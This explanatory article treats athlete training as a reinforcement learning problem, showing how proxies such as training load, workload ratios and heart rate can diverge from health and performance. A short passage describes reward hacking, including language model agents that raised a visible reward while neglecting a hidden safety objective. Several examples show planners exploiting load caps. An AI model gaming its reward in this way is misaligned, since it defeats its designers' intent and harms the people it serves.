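# Reward Functions for Athletic Training and Health: How Measurable Proxies Diverge from Health and Performance

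## Athlete training as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions which ones bring the most reward, a number that its designers decide how to compute. Researchers have built such programs to plan training sessions for athletes, to time the prompts that activity apps send to phones, and to recommend medical treatments. The designers of a program that plans training want the athlete to perform well for years and stay healthy. No sensor measures that outcome, so they build the reward from proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for it, such as running speed, heart rate, or training load (a single number for how much training an athlete has done, computed from distance and power or from heart rate and perceived effort). A program that maximises a proxy can raise it in ways that harm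 the athlete's health or long-term performance.

### A runner, a program and a number

Suppose a program chooses a distance runner's training session each day. Every morning it receives the *state*, a description of the runner consisting of her recent sessions, hours of sleep, resting heart rate and heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats, which many coaches read as a sign of recovery). The program then picks an *action*, such as a rest day, an easy hour or intervals on the track. The runner does the session, her body responds, and the next morning she is in a new state. The *transition* is the rule, usually probabilistic, that links a state and action to the next state. The program also receives a *reward*, which in this example is her speed over a timed kilometre at the end of each day. The *reward function* is the formula that calculates this number from the day's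 measurements. The program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in any state.

The program does not maximise tomorrow's reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, and designers usually discount the later ones:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows today's action, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, a reward months away counts almost as much as one tomorrow.

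The discount factor γ can decide whether the runner gets hurt. In an invented example, a very hard block of training earns one point a day for 28 days, after which she is injured and earns nothing for twelve weeks. A steadier plan earns 0.6 points a day for all 112 days. With γ at 0.99, the hard block has a return of about 24.5 and the steady plan about 40.5, so the program learns the steady plan. With γ at 0.9, the returns are about 9.5 and 6.0, so it learns the hard block, even though the runner and the reward function are the same. A fixed end date can have a similar effect. If the designers stop adding up rewards on race day, an injury in the following week does not lower the return.

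The usual advice for designing a reward function is to reward the result, not the steps that normally lead to it. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, because one rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Athletic training has no result as easy to reward as checkmate, for several reasons.

A hard session makes a runner slower the next day and, if all goes well, faster three weeks later. Rewarding the next day's speed therefore penalises useful training. If the reward is instead based on speed three weeks later, the program has to work out which of about twenty sessions produced the improvement.

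Injury poses a different problem because it is rare on the scale of days. A runner may go months without one, and the injury term in the reward stays at zero whether the program was careful or lucky. Health is even harder to capture in a reward because it is not a single quantity, and an athlete can feel well and test well while heading toward a long breakdown.

A reward function that counts both performance and injury has to set how much injury risk a performance gain is worth. This is a value judgement that better measurement would not settle, and a woman in her last Olympic season and a junior of sixteen could reasonably make it differently. *Deep reinforcement learning-driven personalized training load control algorithm for competitive sports performance* (Xia, Chen and Wang, 2025) makes one such judgement by giving performance gain a weight of 0.4 and low injury risk a weight of 0.3.

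### Overreaching and overtraining

Training works by overload. A session disturbs the body's equilibrium and causes fatigue, and the body adapts during the rest that follows. If hard sessions repeatedly come before the athlete has recovered, fatigue accumulates and performance falls. The severity depends on how long the fall lasts. The standard vocabulary comes from *Prevention, diagnosis and treatment of the overtraining syndrome* (Meeusen, Duclos and colleagues, 2013), which the American College of Sports Medicine issued jointly with its European counterpart, the European College of Sport Science. It uses "overtraining" for the process of intensified training and distinguishes three conditions that may result. *From Fatigue to Overtraining* (2026), a summary of a talk by the sports physician Justin Carrard, puts ordinary tiredness at the mild end of the same scale.

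| Condition | What happens to performance | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Acute fatigue | Dips after a session, as it should | 20 to 30 hours |
| Functional overreaching | Drops for a short time after deliberately heavy training, then returns, sometimes to a higher level | Days to a few weeks |
| Non-functional overreaching | Stagnates or drops, with no later gain | Weeks to months |
| Overtraining syndrome | Stays down despite rest, with fatigue, disturbed mood and disturbance of several body systems | Months, sometimes years |

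Coaches often seek functional overreaching, usually through a training camp. The athletes train too hard for a week or two, get slower, rest, and hope to come back faster than before. Meeusen and colleagues call that rebound supercompensation, but add that evidence for it after deliberate periods of intensified training "is not abundant". Athletes therefore take the risk for a gain that is less certain than the practice suggests.

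More training therefore helps only as long as the athlete can recover from it. Beyond that point, each extra session does harm. Mănescu, Voinea and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular Biomarkers of Training Responses*, observe that the same training can be productive in one athlete and harmful in another, because sleep, food, illness, travel and stress outside sport all change the capacity to recover. In an example from the consensus statement, 13 competitive swimmers began ten days of intensified training at the same volume and relative intensity. Seven completed it, three struggled, and three did so badly that the researchers had to drop them from the study. A reward that rises with training load without limit would push every athlete past what they can recover from. A reward for speed works better, but only if someone measures speed late enough to detect the decline.

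The conditions in the table are hard to tell apart when the program has to choose a session. Meeusen and colleagues point out that the definitions they use separate overreaching from overtraining by how long an athlete needs to recover, not by the type of training or the degree of impairment. A runner who will recover in ten days and a runner who will need three months can therefore look alike on the day of the session. Doctors often recognise overtraining syndrome only in retrospect, and *Hormonal aspects of overtraining syndrome*, a 2017 systematic review, concludes that nobody can set precise limits between the three conditions.

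The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property. A morning's sensor readings do not meet this assumption, because two swimmers with identical readings today may face very different risks if one of them had overtraining syndrome two years ago. According to figures in the consensus statement, 91 per cent of American college swimmers who developed the syndrome in their first season were diagnosed with it again within the next three years, while 34 per cent of those who avoided it in their first season received a first diagnosis in that period.

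No single biomarker diagnoses overtraining, though a good blood test would solve much of the problem. According to Meeusen and colleagues, a reliable marker would have to respond to training load but not to diet or time of day, change before the syndrome sets in, distinguish the effect of one session from that of months of training, and be quick and affordable to measure. No candidate met all these criteria in 2013. Mănescu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 and recommended repeated panels of several markers, read alongside the athlete's performance. This is partly because the same biomarker can mean different things depending on timing, sport, nutrition and the athlete's own baseline, according to the review *From Routine Blood Tests to Metabolomics*.

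In the most promising test for overtraining, the athlete makes two maximal efforts four hours apart and gives blood samples before and after each. Overtrained athletes tend to show a blunted hormonal response to the second effort. The test may help a clinic, but it could hardly supply a daily reward, because two maximal efforts in a day are themselves a heavy load. In practice, doctors diagnose overtraining syndrome by ruling out infections, anaemia, thyroid disease, eating disorders and other explanations for the decline. Meeusen and colleagues consider a loss of performance the only certain sign, and it appears after the harm has begun.

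A learning program also has few examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning normally depends on exploration, which means trying actions that look inferior in case they turn out to be better. Exploring to find a runner's limit would be unethical, because it would mean pushing runners past it. The same ethical constraint limits research. *Overtraining Syndrome Symptoms and Diagnosis* (Weakley, 2022) notes that there is very little published data on elite athletes and that researchers commonly draw their conclusions from overreaching, a milder condition. Designers can use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy from existing records without trying anything new on athletes, but those records have the same shortage of data on overtraining.

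In surveys of endurance athletes, about 10 per cent (range 7 to 21 per cent) experience non-functional overreaching or the overtraining syndrome in a given training cycle. Among elite runners, 60 per cent of women and 64 per cent of men reported at least one episode of the syndrome in their careers. These figures are rough because they rely on athletes' recollection and the diagnosis is imprecise. They still suggest that an eight-week trial could show good results for a program but miss a harm that most elite runners eventually report.

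### Reward hacking and gaming

The runner's measured speed can rise without any improvement in the runner, and it matters who or what brought this about.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a learning system scores higher on its reward while doing worse on the intended outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone rewarded for providing network coverage that hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The drone's policy optimises the reward the engineers implemented, whatever they intended. Researchers first described the problem in simple programs, but it persists in current language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave such models small tasks with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. The models scored well on the reward and poorly on the safety objective, and further training on the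 reward widened the gap.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts such cases into two overlapping groups, and the runner's program could fall into either. In the first, the reward itself is at fault. If the program is rewarded for her speed over a daily kilometre and has a low discount factor, it may learn to keep her permanently fresh, with easy days and a fast kilometre every evening, but too little work for her to improve by spring. This is valid under the scoring rule, so the fix is a different reward. In the second, the designers have left the environment too loosely constrained. If the program also chooses the route for the timed kilometre, it may learn to choose downhill routes, which a fixed course would prevent.

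*Gaming* occurs when a person or an institution, rather than the policy, manipulates the data. For example, the runner might lend her watch to a faster teammate because her place in the squad depends on the speed figure. A subtler form is what psychologists call "faking good". Meeusen and colleagues warn that athletes may answer mood questionnaires so as to appear uniformly well. A better formula will not stop the runner from lending her watch, so the coach has to look at what depends on the number and who can check it.

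Each failure can make the other worse. Once the teammate's kilometre enters the records, the program attributes it to the session it prescribed the day before and will prescribe more sessions like that one. A coach could not tell from the speed figure alone whether the runner had become fitter, the program had found a downhill route or someone else had worn the watch.

Social scientists described the general problem long before anyone applied machine learning to running. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for whichever measure of the money supply had tracked inflation most reliably, but the relationship then broke down. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about these banks when he formulated Goodhart's law, which says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, quoted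 in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper from its July 1975 conference. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997.

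Under Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it should monitor. Campbell had in mind police forces, schools and government offices, where people know which decisions depend on the number, so his law concerns gaming. Goodhart's wording is loose enough to cover both failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant extend Goodhart's law to any system that relies on a metric so heavily that further optimisation does no good or does harm.

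## Training load scores and the attempt to prevent injury by controlling them

Sports scientists noticed that athletes whose training load had risen sharply seemed to get injured more often, and coaches began to control the rise in the hope of preventing injuries. This turned a useful indicator into a target, as central banks had done when they ran into Goodhart's law. Researchers have also tested this approach in a randomised trial.

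### How three formulas score a session

The simplest load score needs no equipment. Half an hour or so after training, the athlete rates how hard the session was on a scale from 0 to 10, and the coach multiplies the rating by the number of minutes:

session-RPE load = minutes × rating

RPE stands for "rating of perceived exertion". The score works for matches and gym sessions as well as running, which helps explain its popularity in team sports.

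The physiologist Eric Banister used heart rate for his *training impulse*, or TRIMP. The formula first expresses the session's average heart rate as a fraction, x, of the heart-rate reserve, which is the gap between resting and maximum heart rate:

x = (exercise heart rate − resting heart rate) / (maximum heart rate − resting heart rate)

TRIMP = minutes × x × 0.64e^(1.92x)

These constants are for men, and the version for women uses 0.86 and 1.67. The exponential weight follows the concentration of lactate in the blood, which rises steeply as exercise gets harder, so a minute of hard running counts for much more than a minute of jogging.

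Cyclists with power meters often use the *Training Stress Score*, which the exercise physiologist Andrew Coggan devised. Its intensity factor is the ride's power, averaged with extra weight on surges, divided by the rider's threshold power. Threshold power is roughly the most power the rider can hold for an hour.

Training Stress Score = 100 × hours × (intensity factor)²

An hour at threshold scores 100, and so do four hours at half of threshold, because 100 × 4 × 0.5² = 100. The other two formulas can also give a short, hard session the same score as a long, easy one.

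| Score | One session | A different session with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Session-RPE | 45 minutes rated 8 | 90 minutes rated 4 |
| TRIMP (men's constants) | 60 minutes at 0.8 of heart-rate reserve | About 171 minutes at 0.5 |
| Training Stress Score | 1 hour at threshold | 4 hours at half of threshold |

For a man with a resting heart rate of 50 and a maximum of 190, the TRIMP row corresponds to either an hour at 162 beats a minute or nearly three hours at 120. With the women's constants, the longer session is about 158 minutes. The exponent determines how many easy minutes count as much as a hard one, and the calculation doesn't require measuring how long either athlete takes to recover.

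A coach who also has the training diary loses little by this, but a program that receives only the score cannot distinguish the two sessions. If the score is also its reward, the program will favour the easiest way to raise it. Suppose a cyclist has six hours a week to train. Training Stress Score rises in proportion to time but with the square of intensity, so the program maximises the score by prescribing six hours as hard as she can ride them. If she has unlimited time and the designers penalise hard sessions, the program can reach the same total with many hours of slow riding.

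These numbers also don't measure injury risk directly. In *Acute*, an editorial on the research, Zouhal, Boullosa and colleagues (2021) report the objection that tissue damage depends on repeated mechanical load, and that training load is not a substitute for it. Running downhill, for example, puts a lot of stress on the knees even though it demands little of the heart.

### The acute:chronic workload ratio

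A load of 2,000 units in a week may be routine for one footballer and far too much for another. The *acute:chronic workload ratio* (ACWR) is an attempt to allow for this by comparing an athlete with her own recent past:

ACWR = load in the last 7 days / average weekly load over a longer period, usually 4 weeks

The ratio of acute to chronic load is based on Banister's model of performance as fitness minus fatigue. Acute load stands for fatigue and chronic load for fitness. According to Zouhal and colleagues, the theory is that an athlete develops well at a ratio between 0.8 and 1.3, which many coaches call the sweet spot. In this theory, an athlete at 1.5 or more is doing much more than she has prepared for, and her risk of injury rises.

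The first study of the ratio and injury followed elite cricket fast bowlers. According to *Wearable sensors for monitoring the internal and external workload of the athlete*, bowlers with a ratio of 0.99 or less had a 4 per cent chance of injury in the following week, and those with a ratio of 1.5 or more had two to four times that risk. The ratio was quickly adopted. The International Olympic Committee suggested using it in a 2016 consensus statement, software companies built it into their products, and some designers of reinforcement learning systems have since put it in their reward functions. *Data-Driven External-Load Analytics*, a study of elite handball, labels every week with a ratio of 1.30 or above as a risk.

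Researchers calculate the ratio in several ways. Some replace the plain average with an exponentially weighted one, in which recent days count for more. A choice that matters more for anyone setting a limit is whether the four-week average includes the current week. In the *coupled* version it does, so this week's load appears both above and below the line. The *uncoupled* version compares this week only with earlier weeks. If A is this week's load and P is the weekly average over the previous three weeks, then:

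uncoupled ratio = A / P

coupled ratio = 4A / (A + 3P)

The coupled ratio understates a jump, because the jump raises the average too. It can never exceed 4, however much the athlete does.

### Growth inside the safe range

As an illustration not taken from any published study, suppose a program is rewarded for training load, and its designers cap the coupled four-week ratio at 1.3 for safety. The program will train the athlete up to that limit. If A is the current week's load and P is the average weekly load over the previous three weeks, the ratio is 4A / (A + 3P). Setting it equal to 1.3 gives A = 3.9P / 2.7, or about 1.44P. The rule therefore permits a week 44 per cent above the average of the previous three, not 30 per cent as the cap might suggest.

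The next week's limit depends on an average that now includes the bigger week. If the runner starts from a steady 30 km a week and the program assigns the limit every week, her training progresses as follows.

| Week | Load relative to the start, coupled limit of 1.3 | Distance | Distance if the limit of 1.3 is uncoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30 km | 30 km |
| 1 | 1.4 | 43 km | 39 km |
| 4 | 2.4 | 73 km | 57 km |
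| 8 | 5.2 | 155 km | 96 km |
| 12 | 11.1 | 332 km | 164 km |

By week 12 the runner is covering 47 km a day, about 11 times the starting load, and the ratio has never left the range. With the uncoupled version, the load grows to about five and a half times its starting level. The ratio limits how fast the load rises but not how high it gets, because a steady rise also raises the baseline. No human coach would follow the rule that far, but a program can respond only to what its designers have put in the state and the reward.

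The lower limit also causes problems. A coupled ratio of 0.8 corresponds to a week at 75 per cent of the previous three-week average. Athletes often taper before a race by cutting their training in half, which gives a ratio of 0.57, so a program that had to stay above 0.8 could not allow this taper. Complete rest is a bigger problem because, after three weeks off, the coupled ratio in the first week back is 4 whether the athlete jogs 1 km or runs 50 km, and the uncoupled ratio requires dividing by zero.

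A designer could handle these cases by capping total load and exempting rest. She would then have to decide how much load is too much for this runner, which the ratio was supposed to determine.

### How strong the link with injury is

This arithmetic doesn't show whether athletes with high ratios get injured more. Ding, Weldon and colleagues (2026), in *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports*, reviewed 41 studies and pooled the results of 16, covering 797 athletes. They used a multilevel model because a single study often reports several results from the same players. A high ratio was associated with more injury, with a Hedges' g of 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.54). Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of standard deviations, so this is a small to moderate association, not a 35 per cent rise in risk.

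The results varied so much that the average is hard to apply to any one team. The I² statistic, the share of variation that chance does not explain, was 95.8 per cent. For injuries defined by lost training or playing time, which clubs most want to avoid, g was 0.01, with a wide interval (−0.34 to 0.37). It was 0.54 for contact injuries and 0.55 for non-contact injuries. This similarity is a little suspicious, because if a high ratio harmed players by overloading unprepared muscles and tendons, one would expect a weaker link with contact injuries. Perhaps an extra match in the week raises both the load and the number of tackles.

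Ding and colleagues also warn that the causation may be reversed. A player with a sore hamstring may train less for several days before the team doctor records an injury, which changes the ratio. Studies handle this problem differently, with some discarding the last three days of data before an injury and others the last seven.

The effect can be large. In *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk*, Bache-Mathiesen, Andersen and colleagues (2023) first fitted a deliberately simple model to data on professional footballers in Qatar. Among players who had trained 150 minutes a day over the previous three weeks, those who trained 20 minutes in the current week had about a 5 per cent probability of injury, against 1 per cent for those who trained 300 minutes. This is probably because injured players had stopped training, but a naive program would treat more training as protective.

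The sharpest criticism of the ratio concerns its arithmetic. In *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play*, Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020) reanalysed three seasons of data from 34 players at an Italian Serie A club, covering 70 injuries. An earlier analysis of the same players had linked the ratio to injury. With the real data, the odds of injury rose by a factor of 2.45 for each one-unit increase in the ratio. This factor was still 1.95 when they replaced every player's chronic load with the same constant, 1,510, so that the denominator no longer reflected how well each player had prepared. When they used random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real chronic loads, the factor averaged 1.53.

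Much of this is a matter of units. An odds ratio gives the effect of a one-unit change, and dividing load by a typical chronic load makes that unit very large. Impellizzeri and colleagues give the example of an odds ratio of 1.001 per metre, which looks negligible. Expressed per kilometre, the same data give an odds ratio of 1.001 to the power of 1,000, or about 2.7.

The researchers also checked how well the ratio separated weeks that led to injury from weeks that did not. They used the c-statistic, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen injury week as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ratio scored 0.574 and acute load alone scored 0.544, on the same data they had used to fit the models. The average ratio was 1.085 before an injury and 1.014 otherwise, both well within the sweet spot.

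In *The loading impact of training and match-play on non-contact muscle injuries*, Enright and colleagues found the same pattern in other footballers. Nearly all of 142 non-contact injuries happened to players whose ratio was between 0.8 and 1.3. Players spend most of their weeks in this range, so the finding does not show that the range is dangerous. But a program could keep every player in it all season and still have most of the injuries.

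Impellizzeri and colleagues conclude that sports scientists should dismiss the ratio and the theory behind it. Their case against the ratio is strong, but 70 injuries at one club are too few to show that an athlete's training history is irrelevant. Bache-Mathiesen and colleagues found some evidence that it matters. Their main model included the current day's load and the load of the previous 27 days separately, without forming a ratio. Risk was highest for players with little or no recent training, lower for those with a great deal, and lowest for those in the middle. Nilsson, Börjesson and colleagues (2023), in *Injury incidence in male elite youth football players*, compared 56 Swedish players' load in the 30 days before an injury with their own usual load. It was lower on average, but rising. Both studies are observational and leave the same doubts about cause. Their results fit the idea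 that returning quickly to training after a period of low load is risky, and that a single ratio describes this risk poorly.

The literature is harder to trust because researchers can choose among definitions. Torstein Dalen-Lorentsen's doctoral thesis, *Training load and health problems in football* (2021), summarises a study in which he and his colleagues analysed one set of youth football data in 108 ways, varying how they calculated the ratio and defined a health problem. The association between the two was statistically significant in 24 of the analyses, with no pattern to suggest which definitions worked. A researcher who ran a few of these analyses and published the best could have reported either a link or the lack of one.

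### The trial in Norwegian youth football

If high ratios cause injuries, keeping ratios down should prevent some. Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues (2020) tested this over a ten-month season in *Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* They randomly assigned 34 elite under-19 teams (16 girls' and 18 boys', with 482 players in total) either to plan training with the ratio or to train as usual.

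Players in the first group rated each session on their phones. According to Dalen-Lorentsen's article about the trial, *Does Load Management Using the Acute*, the software added the coach's plan for the coming week to the load of the past 21 days and calculated each player's coupled ratio. It advised the coach to reduce the load if the ratio would exceed 1.5 and to add some if it would fall below 0.8. This was a simple controller with a coach in the loop. Players in both groups filled in a monthly questionnaire about injuries and illnesses.

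On average, 65.7 per cent of players in the ratio group reported a health problem, against 63.8 per cent in the control group. The ratio group did worse by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 4.1 points better to 7.7 points worse, and the relative risk was 1.01. For substantial health problems, the relative risk was 0.88, which favours the ratio group, but the confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.06 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

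Compliance was patchy. *Facilitators and barriers for implementation of a load management intervention in football*, a survey the researchers carried out after the season, puts the players' reported compliance at 63 per cent. Eight of the eleven coaches in the ratio group answered a question about the software, and five of those eight had used it every week. A defender of the ratio can fairly say that the trial tested an intervention that was only partly followed.

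There are other reasons for caution. The upper limit was 1.5, which in the coupled version allows a week's load to be 80 per cent above the average of the previous three weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about a stricter limit. The main outcome included colds and other illnesses that load management may not affect. The researchers had planned for 600 players, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Training load management to reduce injuries in elite youth football* (2018). The control teams did not record their load, and their coaches may already have been avoiding big jumps, so nobody knows whether their ratios differed much from the other group's.

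The trial makes a large benefit unlikely when ordinary coaches use this kind of software with typical diligence, but it does not prove that managing load is useless. Belief in the method was much stronger than the evidence for it. In the survey, 90 per cent of players and every coach strongly believed that load management could help reduce injury risk.

### Predicting an injury and preventing it

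A measure can predict injury and still be useless for preventing it. *Acute:Chronic Workload Ratio* (2020), an earlier paper by Impellizzeri and other critics, points out that anyone who recommends changing a predictor to change an outcome assumes that the predictor causes the outcome. Most of the studies supporting the ratio only observed athletes, so they could not establish causation.

A footballer who returns after three weeks out with a torn hamstring has a chronic load close to zero, so any normal week of training gives him a very high ratio. He is also more likely than his teammates to get injured, because the muscle has not fully healed, so a high ratio correctly identifies him as being at higher risk. If the coach now halves his training, the ratio falls, but how far the risk falls depends on how much of it came from the training rather than the unhealed muscle. If most of it came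 from the muscle, the lower ratio reflects little reduction in his risk of injury.

*Using Self‐Reported Training Characteristics* followed 7,391 runners who used Garmin watches and compared their injuries over 1,000 km of running. Those who had reported running more than 105 km in a week were among the least likely to get injured. A program that learned from these records might prescribe 105 km a week to everybody, which would be harmful for most beginners. Runners reach such distances partly because their bodies tolerate them, and those who get injured at 50 km a week never join the group. The comparison also makes high-mileage runners look less prone to injury because they finish 1,000 km in about ten weeks, while someone who runs 20 km a week takes nearly a year and has far more time to get hurt.

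Controlling a measure also changes what its values indicate. Before coaches managed the ratio, a high value might have reflected a crowded fixture list, a return from injury or a careless plan. Once software smooths the planned load, the remaining high values have a different mix of causes, and the old association with injury may no longer hold. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this kind of failure as causal, one of several forms of Goodhart's law.

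### One indicator among several

Defenders of the ratio reply that they never meant anyone to use it alone. Hulin and Gabbett, who carried out much of the early research, write in *Indeed association does not equal prediction* that they regret putting "predict" and "predictive" in the titles of their papers. They say that the ratio "should never be viewed in isolation" and that training does not have to stop when it reaches 1.5. They think a coach should also consider the size of the chronic load and other information about the athlete. Zouhal and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out cause and effect, but would not abandon a simple monitoring tool in the meantime.

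Ding and colleagues take a similar but more specific position. They would treat an unusual ratio as a reason to ask about symptoms, sleep, previous injuries and upcoming matches before changing anything, and they advise against using it alone to decide whether an athlete should train or play. *Predicting self‐reported injury status among runners*, a study of runners preparing for the New York City Marathon, gives this approach some support. It recommends staying below a ratio of 1.3, but reports that its models could not accurately predict injuries in individual runners who had not already changed their training. Pain, which a coach can ask about, was one of the strongest factors in those models.

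The reply is reasonable advice for coaches, but it leaves open whether the ratio adds anything to what they learn from the other indicators, which Ding and colleagues list as a question for future research. It also does little to help the designer of an automated planner. A coach who sees a ratio of 1.6 can ask the player how his leg feels and then ignore the ratio. But if a reward function subtracts points whenever the ratio exceeds 1.3, the planner will arrange training to avoid the penalty, regardless of how the leg feels.

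### A rival measure: the single long run

More recent research on runners suggests that a week may be the wrong unit for measuring training load. In *How much running is too much?*, Frandsen, Hulme and colleagues (2025) followed 5,205 adults for 18 months through their Garmin watches. The participants recorded 588,071 runs, and 1,820 participants (35 per cent) reported an injury. The researchers compared each run with the runner's longest in the previous 30 days. The comparison group was runs that were shorter than that longest run or at most 10 per cent longer.

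| Distance beyond the longest run of the past 30 days | Injury rate relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| More than 10 and up to 30 per cent | 1.64 |
| More than 30 and up to 100 per cent | 1.52 |
| More than 100 per cent | 2.28 |

In the same data, Frandsen and colleagues report that higher weekly ratios went with lower injury rates, a negative dose-response relationship. Two of the researchers describe the result more mildly in a BMJ blog post, *How much running is too much?*, saying that they found no clear association. *Assessing the relationship between training load and injury in ultramarathon runners* found no significant effect of the ratio either. These results do not contradict the review by Ding and colleagues, which excluded individual sports, but they make the ratio a doubtful choice for a program that trains runners.

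A weekly total can stay the same even when one run becomes much longer. A runner who normally does four runs of 10 km might replace them one week with a run of 22 km and two of 9 km. Her total is still 40 km and her ratio is 1.0, yet she has more than doubled her longest run, which puts her in the group with the highest injury rate.

The single-run measure looks like the better predictor, at least for middle-aged recreational runners, who made up most of the cohort. Frandsen and colleagues did not test whether limiting it would prevent injuries, since they observed what runners chose to do and did not assign anyone a limit. The risk also did not rise steadily with the size of the jump, since the injury rate was slightly lower for runs in the middle category than for those in the smallest.

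A program could exploit this limit as well. If no run may exceed the longest recent run by more than 10 per cent, the program could lengthen the long run by 10 per cent every week and triple it in twelve weeks. It could also keep every run at 10 km and prescribe two a day, which adds up to 140 km a week without a spike.

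## Speed and heart rate: measures that can improve while the athlete gets worse

Training load measures the work an athlete has done. A designer can try to measure her body's response instead, using a watch and a chest strap to record speed, heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV). As a runner gets fitter, her heart rate at a given speed usually falls, her heart slows down faster when she stops, and her HRV rises. Over months of sensible training, these changes usually indicate progress. But after a few weeks of very heavy training, they can also appear in an athlete who is getting slower.

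### How the heart responds to endurance training

Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up, and parasympathetic nerves slow it down. According to *Mapping HRV in sports science*, a review of the field, long-term endurance training typically strengthens the parasympathetic influence, which lowers resting heart rate and raises heart rate variability (HRV). A trained heart also pumps more blood with each beat, so it needs fewer beats to sustain the same speed.

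*Heart rate recovery* is the number of beats per minute by which the heart rate drops in the first minute after exercise. The usual measure of HRV is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(average of (each interval between beats − the next interval)²)

If four successive intervals last 900, 940, 890 and 930 milliseconds, the differences are 40, 50 and 40, and RMSSD is about 44 milliseconds. A perfectly regular heartbeat would have an RMSSD of zero.

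### Overreached triathletes and runners

*The Development of Functional Overreaching* (Aubry, Hausswirth and colleagues, 2015) studied 31 experienced male triathletes. Ten trained as usual, while the other 21 made every session 30 per cent longer for three weeks. Everyone then tapered for two weeks. Before and after each phase, the athletes cycled against rising resistance until exhausted.

Ten of the 21 athletes on the longer sessions became functionally overreached. Their average peak power fell from 372 to 363 watts, and their fatigue score on a mood questionnaire rose from 4 to 13. They were the only group that got worse, yet their heart rate recovery appeared to improve the most, quickening by an average of 8 beats per minute. After the taper, their power rose to 378 watts and their heart rate recovery returned almost to where it had started. The other 11 kept their power, and their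 heart rate recovery showed no clear change.

*The Impact of Functional Overreaching on Post-exercise Parasympathetic Reactivation in Runners* (Bellenger, Thomson and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in runners. Eleven men trained lightly for a week, then ran 66 minutes a day for two weeks, with more than a third of that time above 88 per cent of their peak heart rate. Their average time for 5 km on a treadmill slowed from 19:35 to 19:57. Meanwhile, their HRV rose, both on waking and after exercise, and their heart rate at a fixed speed fell by 1.43 standard deviations. After a ten-day taper, they averaged 19:09 for the 5 km. HRV after exercise dropped back during the taper, while heart rate at the fixed speed stayed somewhat below its starting value.

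Both experiments were small and included only men, and the rises in HRV were close to the threshold for statistical significance. Both teams also classified athletes as overreached after seeing who had slowed down. This probably exaggerates the decline and the rebound, because an athlete who had a bad day at the second test was more likely to be classified as overreached. Aubry and colleagues acknowledge that the selection could also have affected the heart-rate results.

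### Why an overreached heart slows down

Their heart rate fell faster after exercise partly because the heart had not worked as hard. The overreached triathletes stopped at a lower power, and their peak heart rate fell from 182 to 176 beats per minute. Aubry and colleagues suggest that the brain drives the heart less when the athlete produces less power. The athletes also finished with less lactate in their blood and about half as much adrenaline. Both help keep the heart beating fast after exercise, so with less of them it can slow down sooner. The difference in recovery shrank when the researchers adjusted for peak heart rate, but did not disappear.

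Bellenger and colleagues favour a different mechanism, *parasympathetic hyperactivity*, though they say the exact cause remains unknown. On this account, the nerves that slow the heart become overactive during weeks of heavy training, which raises HRV at rest. During hard exercise, this overactivity stops the sympathetic nerves from speeding the heart up as much as usual, so the heart pumps less blood at full effort and the athlete slows down. The runners' peak heart rate did fall, from 184 to 177 beats per minute, and returned to 184 after the taper.

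A runner's heart rate can be low because the runner is fit and each beat moves more blood, or because the runner is overreached and the heart cannot speed up normally.

### What a heart-rate reward would have paid

The averages from the two experiments show how different reward functions would have scored each phase. The last row divides the runners' speed in the 5 km test by their peak heart rate, because Bellenger and colleagues do not report their average.

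| Reward | Before heavy training | After heavy training | After the taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triathletes' peak power | 372 W | 363 W | 378 W |
| Triathletes' heart rate recovery | 38 beats | 45 beats | 39 beats |
| Runners' speed over 5 km | 15.3 km/h | 15.0 km/h | 15.7 km/h |
| Runners' metres per heartbeat | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

A program rewarded for heart rate recovery would have scored highest when the triathletes were weakest. It would then have lost nearly all of that gain during the taper, when their power rose by 15 watts, and so would learn to avoid tapers.

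Speed per heartbeat includes performance, but it can still rise when runners slow down. The runners lost 2 per cent of their speed and nearly 4 per cent of their peak heart rate, so the ratio went up. To two decimal places, it was the same when they were overreached as when they were at their best. The result would have been worse in the fixed-speed test. Speed cannot change there, so the reward depends only on heart rate, which fell furthest after the heavy training.

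A daily reward for waking HRV would have favoured continuing the heavy training. In an earlier study that Bellenger and colleagues describe, the rise in HRV was trivial during the first week of heavy training, small on days 8 to 10 and moderate on days 11 to 14, so the reward would have grown as the training went on. Rewarding a fall in HRV instead would not help, because it would penalise the rise that comes with real gains in fitness.

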